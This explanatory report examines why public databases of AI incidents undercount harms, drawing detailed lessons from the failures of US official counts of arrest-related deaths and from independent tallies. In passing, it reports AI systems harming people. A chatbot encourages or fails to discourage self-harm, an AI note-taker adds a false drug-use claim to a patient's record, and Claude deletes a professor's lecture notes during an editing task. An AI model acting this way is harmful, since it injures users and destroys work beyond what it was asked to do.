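# Counting AI harms when official reports miss most of them: lessons from arrest-related deaths

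## How a harm becomes an entry in a count

An AI incident is a harmful event that implicates an artificial intelligence system, such as when a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian or police arrest the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. Some definitions also include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. No government keeps a general count of AI incidents. Few laws require AI companies to report them, and those laws are narrow, so most of what the public knows about the number of AI harms comes from databases that outsiders compile from the news.

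Killings by police in the United States have a similar history, but statisticians have measured how many the official count missed. In 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), part of the US Department of Justice, started the Arrest-Related Deaths (ARD) program as a census of every death during arrest. BJS later asked the research institute RTI International to check it. In *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015) found that over eight years of data the program had recorded at most 49% of the killings by police that it should have, and perhaps as few as 36%. It missed the rest even though it was backed by a statute and had a coordinator in every state, and even though deaths are fairly unambiguous to count. AI harms are often much harder to recognise, and nobody has the job of counting them all.

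The 49% figure measures coverage, the share of all real cases under a stated definition that a list contains. The undercount is the share the list misses. Both depend on the definition. BJS also wanted the program to include deaths during arrest from illness, overdose and accident. Banks and colleagues thought those were even harder to find than killings, so coverage of all arrest-related deaths was probably lower than 49%.

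An independent tally is a count kept by journalists, researchers or volunteers rather than by the institutions whose conduct it records. For AI there are three large public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes in news articles and other reports from a community of contributors, and human editors sort them into numbered incidents. The numbers on its *Chatbot developers* page ran as high as 1783 in late November 2026. The AIAAIC Repository also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. It began in June 2019 as a private project and is now an independent public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged it with AIID in September 2026 and obtained 2,872 distinct incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which software assembles from news articles, listed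 about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026.

Calling AIM an "independent tally" is a little loose, because the OECD's member governments also use AI, but like the other two it does not rely on companies to report. Its count of entries also needs careful interpretation. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed the hazards, grouped repeated entries and set aside events already in AIID or AIAAIC, 6,129 AIM incidents remained.

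### Lists, estimates and rates

Three different numbers can answer the question "how many?", and much confusion about AI harms comes from reading one as another.

An estimate of all cases includes those that appear on no list. Banks and colleagues compared the ARD records with the Supplementary Homicide Reports (SHR), a separate FBI collection which includes killings by police that were classed as justifiable, and found 5,324 killings on at least one of the two lists. They used the overlap between the lists to estimate a total of 7,427, which means that about 2,100 killings (28%) were on neither. This estimate assumes that police agencies absent from both collections killed nobody. If those agencies instead resembled the ones that did report, ARD coverage drops to 36%, which implies a total near 9,900.

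A rate is the number of cases divided by exposure, the amount of use or contact in which the harm could have occurred. An example is killings per 100,000 arrests.

For AI, the three can differ greatly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States came to them for support. They found two matching entries in AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Although the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, the rate fell from roughly 60 in every hundred conversations to 33, because the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support grew from about 4 million to about 12 million.

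These estimates are rough. They apply figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues claim only medium confidence in them. An entry can also cover more than one case. A few of the 12 entries for 2025 summarised many cases, and with those included, the software that the researchers used put the number of harms behind the 12 entries at between 10,014 and 110,025. Even the top of that range is under 3% of 4 million. AIM had the opposite problem, with more matches than cases. Its 77 matches for 2025 came down to three individual cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. A database can supply a minimum for the number of harms, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use it, but somebody has to clean it first.

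### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six successive filters, all of which a harm must pass to get an entry in a public database.

Before a harm can be counted, somebody has to notice it. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI note-taking tool had added a false claim of drug use to her medical record during an appointment. Green found out about the claim, but a patient who never reads her file, and whose doctor never mentions the claim, would not know there was anything to report.

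Then somebody has to attribute the harm to AI. A job applicant who gets a rejection email cannot tell whether a manager read the application or a program scored it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, among the AIID entries for the summer of 2026, an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants for employers. If the scoring was secret, rejected applicants had no reason to suspect that software was involved.

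A more mundane obstacle is that a record of the harm has to be made and survive. In a common kind of telephone fraud, the caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Unless the victim recorded the call, the only evidence left afterward is the bank transfer and the victim's memory of the voice.

Disclosure depends on whoever holds the record. Imagine a bank that discovers its fraud-detection software has frozen several hundred accounts by mistake. Staff unlock the accounts and write an internal note, and the mistake stays private unless a customer goes to a newspaper. In a much graver case, OpenAI flagged and reviewed a user's violent chats and banned the account before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. By the company's own account, as the AI Incident Database summarises it, OpenAI did not alert the police before the attack. Companies seldom volunteer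 such information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. All of those incidents had become public by some other route, so the figure doesn't cover incidents that never became public.

Even a published report counts only if someone adds it to the database. In Kosovo, local media had covered a series of fabricated videos of politicians and voters, but media abroad had paid little or no attention. Reports around the country's election led Atherton, who compiles incidents for AIID, to look closely at the local coverage and then work backwards in time. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incident numbers that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo.

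Last, the report has to fit the database's definition. In November 2026 AIM had an entry about Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. He recovered the files, but AIM's software still classed the event as an incident. A database that included only lasting losses would leave it out. Databases also differ on near misses. AIID includes them, the OECD classes them as hazards, and AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), covers events that only potentially cause harm.

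Together, differences in capture and scope affect which incidents a researcher finds in each database. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They had excluded duplicates, so these numbers don't show how many child-related incidents each database held in total, but a researcher who relied on AIID alone would have started from a very different picture.

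The filters also favour some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the harms most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. Their example is a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media. Cases of algorithmic bias that surface through lawsuits have a moderate chance. Near the bottom they put a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The ranking is based on reasoning about how news works, not on measured probabilities. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* similarly warns that the database represents "public incidents",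 those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

### Why a rising count can mean better reporting

An invented example shows how much the filters matter together. Suppose that 1,000 AI harms occur in a year, and that each of the six filters lets through 80% of the cases that reach it. The share that ends up in the database is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or 262 entries. Every step works fairly well and three-quarters of the harms still vanish. Now let one filter, disclosure for instance, pass only 20%. The share becomes 0.8⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.07, and the database ends the year with 66 entries.

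Suppose a new law makes companies disclose more, and the weak filter recovers from 20% to 80%. The following year also has 1,000 harms, but the database gains 262 entries, up from 66. Anyone who read the entries as harms would conclude that AI had become four times as dangerous. If the number of harms had instead fallen by half, to 500, the database would still have gained 131 entries, about twice as many as the year before.

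The same arithmetic limits how much editors can improve a database. They control capture and scope, the last two filters. If they perfected both while disclosure stayed at 20%, they would have 102 entries out of 1,000 harms. The filters also distort the mix of entries. Suppose there are 1,000 sudden harms that pass every filter at 80%, and 1,000 slow ones that pass one filter at 20% and the rest at 80%. Sudden harms would then be half of all harms but 80% of the entries.

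Coverage is only one of the things that can push a count up. Mengesha and colleagues, and likewise Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, split a raw count into three factors, which amount to a multiplication:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × coverage.

A rise in the count can come from any factor on the right, and the count alone does not show which. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI-related incidents in AIID rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024. AI use spread quickly in those years, so exposure grew. Coverage may have changed in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine attract fewer journalists. The OECD says that incidents in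 its own monitor seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news.

The police figures contain a measured change of this kind. Banks and colleagues estimated that the ARD program's coverage had reached between 59% and 69% by 2011, depending on the method, after changes in how the program found cases. The method that gives 69% for 2011 gives 49% for the whole period. If police had killed the same number of people every year, a rise in coverage from 49% to 69% would have increased the program's count by about two-fifths.

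*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which collects voluntary aviation safety reports, states that they cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. Atherton similarly warns that AIID's clusters partly reflect what its editors happened to research in a given quarter. An empty record calls for the same caution, and Abraham and colleagues class a harm with no recorded incidents as a case of "absence of evidence". Before Atherton's search, AIID contained none of the 15 Kosovo incidents, the earliest of which dates from August 2025.

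## Why US official counts of arrest-related deaths failed

Police departments almost always have a record when their officers kill someone. Most of the killings missing from the ARD program were lost later, somewhere between the country's roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies and the federal office responsible for counting them.

The program grew out of a journalist's count. In 1995 Mike Masterson, a reporter at New Jersey's *Asbury Park Press*, used news coverage to estimate that more than 1,000 people had died in local jails across the country in four months. According to the news site The Appeal, he was shocked to find no official data and went to Washington to hand out his article to lawmakers. Congress unanimously passed the Death in Custody Reporting Act in 2000. Under the act, states were to report every three months on each person who died in jail, in prison, on the way there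 or in the process of arrest. Each report was to include at least the person's name, sex, race, ethnicity and age, the time and place of death, and a short account of what happened.

Little funding backed the reporting duty. It applied to states that received federal grants for building prisons and keeping violent offenders in them longer. Those grants were funded only from fiscal year 1996 to fiscal year 2001, according to *Death in Custody Reporting Act* (James, 2023), a briefing for Congress. BJS did not start collecting data on arrest-related deaths until 2003, after that funding had ended. The Act expired in 2006, but the program continued.

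### The route from a police department to BJS

Suppose officers in a small town shot a man dead after a chase. Their department did not report directly to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). Instead, a state reporting coordinator, usually someone in a state criminal justice agency or public safety department, was responsible for finding the death. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Planty, Burch and colleagues, 2015), BJS's own review of the data's quality, describes the process. The coordinator might hear of the shooting from the police, a medical examiner or the local paper, and would then ask the department to fill in an incident form. If the department did not, the coordinator could complete the form from an autopsy report or a news story. At the end of the reporting period, the coordinator sent BJS the incident forms and a summary with the state's total, entering a zero if no deaths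 had been found. BJS staff checked that each death fell within the program's scope and added it to the national file.

BJS suggested ways to find deaths but did not require any of them. In 2011, 26 of the 45 states whose methods BJS knew relied mainly on media and web searches, so the official count in more than half the country depended on journalists to find the deaths. Banks and colleagues describe all 26 as relying on media alone, but the more detailed breakdown by Planty and colleagues lists only 16 with no other method. Eight states depended mainly on reports from police agencies and five on medical examiners' databases. Some coordinators watched the local television news or read the newspaper, others set up web alerts, and no two of the 26 states followed the same procedure.

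Police departments did not always help once a coordinator had found a case. One coordinator told the Bureau of Justice Statistics that only about half of the agencies returned the completed form.

The SHR used a separate route, in which a police agency could send details of the homicides in its area to a state crime-reporting office, which passed them to the FBI. This was also voluntary, and Florida sent nothing for the whole period that RTI studied. The SHR's design also groups killings by officers that are not classed as justifiable with ordinary murders, so nobody can identify them in the file.

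### What the 2015 assessment found

BJS ordered the assessment partly because its own numbers had risen unexpectedly. The program had previously recorded an average of 406 killings by police a year, but it recorded 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011, after BJS staff began searching the web for cases themselves. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, a summary by Banks, Couzens and Planty that BJS published in October 2015, says that this increase and wider doubts about coverage led BJS to suspend the collection while it investigated.

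The ARD program's coverage of 36% to 49% for 2003–09 and 2011 rested on 3,620 recorded killings. The SHR had 3,385, or 46% of the estimated total at best, and even someone who combined the two would have found at most 72%. Coverage did improve, as these estimates from the Bureau of Justice Statistics show:

| Year | ARD coverage, low estimate | ARD coverage, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 27% | 42% |
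| 2007 | 40% | 51% |
| 2009 | 40% | 55% |
| 2011 | 59% | 69% |

The improvement was not steady, with dips in 2005 and 2008.

The ARD program recorded 1,095 killings from 2003 to 2005 and the SHR recorded 1,082. These similar totals were no evidence that either list was complete, or even that they contained the same people. California had 354 killings in the SHR and 160 in the ARD data, while Florida had 98 in the ARD data and none in the SHR. Taking the higher figure for each state in each year gives a total of 1,489, which is still only a minimum. In 2011, Iowa, Minnesota and Arkansas each reported killings to both systems, but RTI could not match any of them across the two.

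RTI found no meaningful differences in age, sex or race between the killings recorded in the two systems. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who used the data to study who gets killed, but it isn't conclusive, because the comparison includes only killings that at least one system recorded.

The assessment covered only killings. About two in five of the 4,813 deaths that the ARD program recorded from 2003 to 2009 had other causes, including suicide (11%), intoxication (11%), accidental injury (6%) and natural causes (5%). RTI had no second national list of such deaths to compare with, so nobody knows what share of them the program caught.

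### Where the missing deaths dropped out

Between 42 and 47 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) reported in any one year, and only 36 reported every year from 2003 to 2011. BJS staff sometimes looked for deaths in states that had not reported, again mostly through the media.

Within participating states, many police agencies never appeared in the data. Over the eight years covered, 1,261 agencies had at least one killing in the ARD program and 881 had one in the SHR. Most of the other 17,000 or so probably had nothing to report, since killings by police are rare and most of the agencies that did appear had one in only one year. But BJS could not tell which agencies had no deaths and which had failed to report them, because it had no agency-by-agency returns to check and did not survey the agencies. A zero on a state's summary form meant only that the coordinator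 had found no deaths, and the coordinator could have missed some. This uncertainty accounts for the wide gap between RTI's low and high estimates of the total.

Agencies that did report also left cases out. For 2006–09, BJS compared the two systems agency by agency. If a department had one killing in the ARD data and three in the SHR, the ARD program must have missed at least two. Adding up such gaps, BJS found at least 701 killings that were in the SHR but not in the ARD data, and at least 935 that were in the ARD data but not in the SHR. Part of the problem was that many police officers take the "process of arrest" to mean handcuffing suspects and reading them their rights. They did not think of a man shot while running away as an arrest-related death, though the program's definition included him.

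It is hard to say how much of the undercount came from agencies that reported nothing and how much from cases that reporting agencies left out. The 701 and 935 include both. If a department had one killing in eight years, leaving out that case and never reporting at all look the same in the data. In RTI's record matching, 82% of the ARD killings with no match in the SHR came from an agency for which the SHR had no killing of anyone of the same sex that year. That looks more like agencies failing to report than like agencies reporting some killings and hiding others, but small numbers of killings per agency would produce much the same pattern.

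Weak enforcement may have contributed to the undercount, but legal duties to report did not fix it where they existed. Participation in the ARD program was voluntary and brought no direct payment, although coordinators based in state statistical centres had received some federal funds for the work. After 2006 BJS also let states choose their own reporting schedule. California and Texas both had state laws that required agencies to report these deaths, but in 2011 the program still missed about a fifth of the killings that either it or the SHR recorded in California, and 14% of those in Texas. How states found cases also made little difference. That year the program captured 80% of the killings known to either system in states that relied mainly on police reports, and 85% in states that relied on medical examiners. The gap was somewhat larger when states were grouped by where their coordinator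 worked, at 76% for state law enforcement agencies and about 87% for statistics offices and prosecutors' offices. RTI did not conclude that either factor explained the differences between states.

Prisons and jails offer a more informative comparison. BJS counted deaths in them under the same Act and continued after the Act expired. James reports average annual response rates of 98% for local jails and 100% for state prisons. BJS collected the death counts directly from the institutions, which are easy to list and far fewer than police agencies (there are around 3,000 jails). A high response rate does not guarantee full coverage, because a jail can return a form that omits a death. It is also easier to establish who was in a cell than who was "in the process of arrest". Still, the contrast suggests that the ARD program suffered less from the wording of the law than from having no full list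 of respondents and nobody responsible for asking each one.

### Deaths recorded under the wrong cause

Death certificates, a third official source, have a different problem. They record nearly all of the deaths but fail to show that police were involved.

When someone dies from a suspected crime, a medical examiner or coroner writes the cause of death and how the injury occurred on the death certificate. Software and trained coders then convert the text into a standard code, which for killings by police should be "legal intervention". But the form has no instruction to mention police. If police kill a man and the certifier writes only that he died of a gunshot wound in an altercation, the death is recorded in the National Vital Statistics System as an ordinary homicide.

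*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in *The Lancet*, compared death certificates with three databases that journalists and volunteers had compiled from news reports and public records. The researchers estimated that police killed 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018 and that the certificates failed to attribute 17,100 of those deaths, or 55.5%, to police. In 2018 alone the share was 51.8%. Over the whole period, it ranged from 16.4% in Maryland to 83.7% in Oklahoma. It was 59.5% for Black people, 56.1% for white people and 50.0% for Hispanic people, so the official figures somewhat understated racial disparities as well as the total.

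The older part of this estimate is less certain than its narrow error range suggests. The researchers used comparison data only from 2005 onwards. For the 25 years before that, they extrapolated backwards by assuming that the misclassification rate within each state and racial group had changed only in line with the proportion of recorded police killings that involved firearms. They also treated The Counted, the *Guardian* newspaper's database for 2015 and 2016, as complete, though it was not quite complete.

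A test on a single year, 2015, supports the main finding without that extrapolation. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) matched the *Guardian*'s cases to individual death records. It estimated that there were 1,166 deaths. Death certificates had correctly labelled 524 of them, or 45%, while the *Guardian* had counted 1,086.

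Some of the misclassification is probably innocent, caused by a vague form and untrained certifiers. In small rural counties, the coroner may be a mortician or the sheriff. But many medical examiners and coroners work for or within police departments. In a 2011 survey of members of their national association, 22% said an elected or appointed official had pressed them to change a cause or manner of death, though the survey was not specifically about police killings.

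### A penalty that moved the count

Congress tried again with the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013, which became law in December 2014. The new law required federal agencies to report, which the 2000 Act had not. If a state failed to report, the Justice Department could withhold up to 10% of the state's allocation from JAG, the main federal grant for local criminal justice.

The sanction had the unintended effect of taking the collection away from BJS. By law, BJS may use its data only for statistics and research. The Justice Department concluded that BJS therefore could not run a collection that might cost a state money, and it gave the job to the Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA), which hands out the grants. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disputed this reasoning, pointing out that the 2000 Act had also tied reporting to grants and BJS had managed the collection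 anyway. James notes that under the older law nobody had to use the data to decide whether a state had complied, which may explain the department's view.

Moving the collection from BJS to BJA went badly, whatever the legal merits. BJS had by then tested a new method that combined media searches with direct enquiries to police and medical examiners. BJA at first also proposed to check states' reports against news coverage, but the department dropped that check in 2018. States began reporting to BJA in October 2019, nearly five years after the Act became law.

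The old and new collections ran side by side for three months, so BJS could compare them. Prisons and jails reported 1,264 deaths to BJS for the last quarter of 2019, while BJA received reports of 744. Eleven states told BJA that nobody had died in their prisons, although the same states had reported 152 prison deaths to BJS. BJS nonetheless closed its own collection, the one part of the system that had worked well, in March 2021 because the White House budget office had decided that running both would burden the states.

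The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked state websites and Mapping Police Violence, an independent database, and found nearly 1,000 deaths in fiscal year 2021 that states had not reported to BJA. By the Royal Examiner's account of the Senate findings, 649 were arrest-related and 341 were prison deaths that the states themselves had disclosed online. About 70% of the records that BJA did receive lacked at least one item required by law. In *Uncounted Deaths in America's Prisons and Jails* (2022), a U.S. Senate investigative subcommittee blamed the Justice Department for mismanaging the transfer from BJS to BJA.

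In its own check for fiscal year 2022, the department took 1,450 arrest-related deaths from Mapping Police Violence and the *Washington Post*'s database of police shootings, and found that states had reported 605 of them, or 42%. That is well below the 59% to 69% that RTI estimated for the ARD program in 2011. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because RTI counted only killings and included an estimate of those missing from every list. But adding unlisted deaths to the 1,450 would tend to lower the 42% further.

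The collection had moved away from the government's statisticians so that the department could impose the 10% penalty, but as of September 2022 it had never done so. It explained that a state may have no power to make a city police department hand over information, so the penalty would fall on the wrong government. From fiscal year 2023 the department required each state to submit a plan for collecting the data, and it promised to compare the data with news-based sources every year.

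*How We Analyzed the Justice Department's Death in Custody Data* (Mahajan, 2025) describes how BJA put summary tables online in November 2024 without realising that visitors could download the individual records behind them. The Marshall Project (2025), the nonprofit news organisation where Mahajan works, compared about 25,000 records from 2019 to 2023 with independent lists of deaths and found at least 681 people missing. The comparison started from names that activists, academics and readers had already collected, so 681 is a minimum and can't be used to calculate what share of all deaths the records captured. Deaths that were in the records could also be misclassified. The records listed George Floyd, whose killing by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020 set off protests around the world, under "homicide", the category for people killed by other civilians.

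### What the government publishes now

The FBI runs a separate National Use-of-Force Data Collection. It asks agencies to report every incident in which police force kills or seriously injures someone, and every time an officer fires at or towards a person. In 2016 BJS proposed that the FBI run a joint collection that also covered arrest-related deaths, but the police task force helping to design the FBI's program rejected the idea, partly out of fear that the Justice Department would punish agencies for what they reported. Participation in the FBI's collection is voluntary, and it excludes deaths that don't involve police force, such as a fatal overdose in the back of a patrol car.

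The Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA) publishes the closest thing to a current national figure for deaths in state and local custody, the *State Reported Deaths in Custody Interactive Tables*. They cover fiscal years 2020 to 2024, were last revised by BJA in December 2025, and separate deaths during arrest from those in prisons and jails. BJA states that the tables are not official federal statistics and does not vouch for their accuracy or completeness. It hides any count of five or fewer to protect privacy. It also advises against using the tables to follow trends from year to year and warns that they may not support accurate comparisons between states.

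BJS still publishes official statistics on deaths during arrest. Its seventh annual report under the 2013 Act, for fiscal year 2024, came out around the start of October 2026, according to *Justice Department Releases Federal Deaths in Custody and During Arrest Statistics* (2026). The report covers only federal agencies, such as the FBI and the US Marshals, so it does not include fatal shootings by city police.

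## How independent tallies of police killings were built and checked

While the Justice Department's count of arrest-related deaths was failing, a newspaper editor in Nevada, two national newsrooms and an advocacy group built their own lists. None could compel a police department to answer, and they worked mainly from local news. By October 2015, FBI director James Comey was calling it unacceptable that two newspapers had become the lead source on violent encounters between police and civilians.

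### Four lists

D. Brian Burghart was editing the *Reno News & Review*, an alternative weekly, when he launched Fatal Encounters in 2014. He first planned to have volunteers file public records requests with police agencies. By his account in Fatal Encounters' *Methodology*, the project made about 2,500 requests before he gave them up as the main method because they were inefficient and expensive. He then posted partial records of about 5,000 deaths on a spreadsheet that anyone could edit, and copied entries to a locked sheet once he had checked them against the news. In August 2014, when a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri, set off protests, vandals damaged the open sheet faster than he could repair it. He replaced it with a submission form and from December relied mostly on paid researchers, who searched newspaper archives state by state and year by year, back to 2000. They finished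 in November 2017. Paid researchers had submitted about 85% of the project's 6,900 records by June 2015, though the press often described it as crowdsourced.

The *Guardian* launched The Counted in June 2015, after about three months of preparation. Its staff told Knight Lab that they began with data from Fatal Encounters and from Killed by Police, another independent list (*An inside look at The Guardian's effort to document deaths*, 2015). Readers could send tips, but every entry also rested on a local news report, except for five deaths that the paper's own reporters uncovered.

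The *Washington Post* counted only fatal shootings by on-duty officers. Kimberly Kindy, one of its reporters, explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Over 700 people killed by police this year. But who's counting?* (2015) that reporters could hope to find every shooting, whereas an officer's role in a car crash or a death in custody is harder to establish. The *Post*'s *Fatal Force database README* required at least two sources for each record and an editor's approval before publication.

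The advocacy group Campaign Zero started Mapping Police Violence in 2015, with records going back to 2013. At first the project drew mostly on Fatal Encounters, the *Post*, other media sources and official data from a few states. It now runs its own search. Software collects articles through Google Alerts and discards duplicate and irrelevant ones, a researcher enters each new case, and a second researcher checks it. The staff try to wait about two weeks before publishing, because the first account of a killing often comes only from the police.

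| List | Years covered | Deaths included | Main sources | Running in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal Encounters | 2000–2021 | Deaths during encounters with police, including suicides and car chases | News archives and alerts, records requests, volunteers, other lists | No |
| The Counted | 2015–2016 | Deaths arising directly from encounters with police, except self-inflicted ones | Local news, tips, other lists, own reporting | No |
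| *Washington Post* | 2015–2024 | Fatal shootings by on-duty officers | Local news, police websites, social media, other lists | No |
| Mapping Police Violence | 2013 onwards | Deaths from force used by on-duty or off-duty officers | News alerts, some official data; formerly also the *Post* and Fatal Encounters | Yes |

### Why totals for the same year differ

For 2015, Fatal Encounters lists 1,596 deaths, The Counted 1,146 and the *Post* 995. Most of the difference comes from the rules in the table. *Using Crowd-Sourced Data to Explore Police-Related-Deaths in the United States (2000–2017)* (Finch, Beck and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the Fatal Encounters records by cause. The 2015 figure includes 272 deaths in vehicle pursuits and 113 suicides, and without those it falls to 1,211, within 6% of The Counted. After researchers removed cases such as domestic violence by officers, The Counted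 had 1,008 deaths by gunfire, close to the *Post*'s total.

BJS checked two of the lists case by case against its own news search for June to August 2015, which had found 376 arrest-related deaths. The *Guardian* had 290 of them and the *Post* 262. But of the 267 that were homicides, meaning deliberate killings whether justified or not, the *Guardian* had 263 and the *Post* 255. Of the 12 homicides the *Post* lacked, four involved off-duty officers, six involved force other than gunfire and one happened during booking. BJS had too little information to classify the remaining one.

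Some cases are disputed under any rule. Nick Selby, a detective who ran a police data company, objected to the *Guardian* including Jermaine Benjamin, whose death the medical examiner had attributed to an overdose. The news report that the *Guardian* cited opened with the family's belief that deputies had used excessive force. The *Guardian*'s rules excluded drug overdoses in custody, so whether Benjamin should be counted depended on whether its reporters believed the medical examiner or the family.

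Comparisons between tallies can mislead when differences in scope go unnoticed. For 2009, USC Schaeffer Center's *Police Homicides in the United States* gives 1,157 "police homicides" in Fatal Encounters, against 496 from BJS and 414 from the FBI. A footnote says the gap is not simply a matter of definitions, since almost all the deaths in Fatal Encounters involved firearms. A later breakdown by Finch and colleagues contradicts this. Of the 1,255 deaths it lists for 2009, including later additions, only 779 were from gunshots, while 251 were from vehicle pursuits and 126 were suicides. The Schaeffer article's "police homicides" apparently include everyone in the database, since its figure for 2017, 1,751, equals the later breakdown's total for all causes.

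The two official figures cover only killings by police, so comparing them with all 1,255 deaths exaggerated the official undercount. Removing pursuits and suicides leaves 878 deaths, a fairer comparison, though this total still includes a few overdoses and medical emergencies and omits any chase in which police deliberately rammed a car. BJS had 56% of these 878 deaths, instead of 43% of the original total, and the FBI had 47% instead of 36%. The new BJS figure is very close to RTI's high estimate of the ARD program's coverage in 2009, which was 55%.

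Fatal Encounters also includes deaths that police force did not directly cause, so its unfiltered total overstates the number of people killed by police force. Sociologists writing in The Conversation started with 9,795 deaths from 2012 to 2018, 88% of them men. After they excluded deaths not directly caused by police force, 6,295 adult male victims remained.

### Checking the lists against official records

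Researchers have no perfect list of police killings to compare the independent lists with. To check how complete those lists are, they have looked for deaths in other records and checked whether the lists included them.

In one such test, researcher Lance Farman sent records requests to a random sample of 328 police agencies in 11 states, and 246 replied. Fatal Encounters already listed every death the agencies reported in nine of the states. It was missing one in Connecticut and eight in Florida, which the project then added. It also included a substantial number of deaths that the agencies had left out. The result is encouraging, but a quarter of the agencies never replied, and the sample did not include California or Texas.

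Farman also found that Fatal Encounters had 99.1% of the deaths in Killed by Police, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Fatal Encounters had imported cases from Killed by Police. The reverse comparison is more informative, and it showed that Killed by Police had only 91.4% of the deaths in Fatal Encounters.

In a 2017 study, Feldman and colleagues used death certificates, which do not depend on news coverage. They took the 1,146 deaths in The Counted for 2015 and removed 60 that fell outside the official definition of a death by "legal intervention". These were mostly people struck by police vehicles and people whose deaths in custody had no clear link to officers' actions. They sent the other 1,086 names, with approximate years of birth, to the National Death Index, a restricted federal database of death records. The index had matches for 991, with the cause of death that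 officials had recorded. The researchers assumed that officials had classified the 95 unmatched deaths correctly at the same rate.

The researchers estimated that 487 deaths were in both sources, 599 only in The Counted and 36 only in the death certificates. From this overlap, they inferred that another 44 were in neither. The Counted therefore included 93.1% of the estimated 1,166 deaths, compared with 45% for death certificates. The main weakness of this estimate is that both sources depend partly on what police disclose, so a death that police obscure could be missing from both. When the researchers assumed a connection between the sources as strong as one measured for records of killings in Syria, the estimated total rose to 1,233 and The Counted's coverage fell to 88.1%.

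Death certificates misclassified 53% of the matched shootings but 86% of the matched deaths that did not involve a gun, including 40 of the 46 that followed the use of a Taser. They misclassified 38% of deaths in the richest fifth of counties and at least 58% in each of the other fifths.

The researchers could not tell which deaths The Counted had missed. Of the estimated 80 missed deaths, 44 were inferred statistically and 36 came from subtracting matched deaths from anonymous monthly totals, so the researchers had no names or circumstances to examine. They suspected that rural deaths were more likely to be missing, because rural areas have less local news coverage and some rural newspapers are not online.

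### How BJS tested news searches

BJS was better able to find out what journalists miss because its redesigned program followed a news search with a survey of police and death investigators.

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, 2016) describes how software classified more than 2 million articles in about a year and passed some 250,000 to human readers. The team gave extra weight to articles about little-covered deaths when training the software, because it might otherwise have learned to recognise only the widely covered ones. From June 2015 to March 2016, the search found 1,348 potential arrest-related deaths. It found only one article for 18% of them.

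For deaths in June, July and August 2015, BJS then surveyed 840 police agencies and 374 medical examiners' and coroners' offices. Some had a death that was already in the news, while others were large agencies or part of a random sample with no known death. About 71% of the police agencies and 59% of the medical offices replied. Planty and colleagues give the final results, in which the survey added 48 deaths to the 376 from the news:

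| Manner of death | All deaths found | First found in the news | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 268 | 267 | 99.6% |
| Suicide | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| Accident | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Natural causes | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Undetermined or unknown | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Total | 424 | 376 | 89% |

The 99.6% is a share of the killings that BJS knew about. A killing that the press didn't report, by an agency that ignored the survey, would not be counted. BJS also consulted the *Guardian*, the *Post* and other independent lists while compiling its news-based cases, so the figure doesn't measure what its software could have found alone. Even so, surveying agencies and offices with no known death added only five deaths, none of them a killing. The other 43 deaths that the survey added came from agencies already linked to a death in the news.

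Better searching would have recovered some of the 48. In the preliminary analysis, BJS staff searched the news again and found coverage of 14 but none of the other 34.

The agencies also made mistakes. They denied 62 of the deaths that BJS had found in the news, but further research showed that 56 of them belonged in the count. Some respondents did not accept that a suicide during an encounter with police was an arrest-related death. Of the 131 additional deaths that agencies submitted, BJS rejected 83, about half of them because the person had died in a jail or prison. The news search also produced false positives, including two people who the agencies said were still alive.

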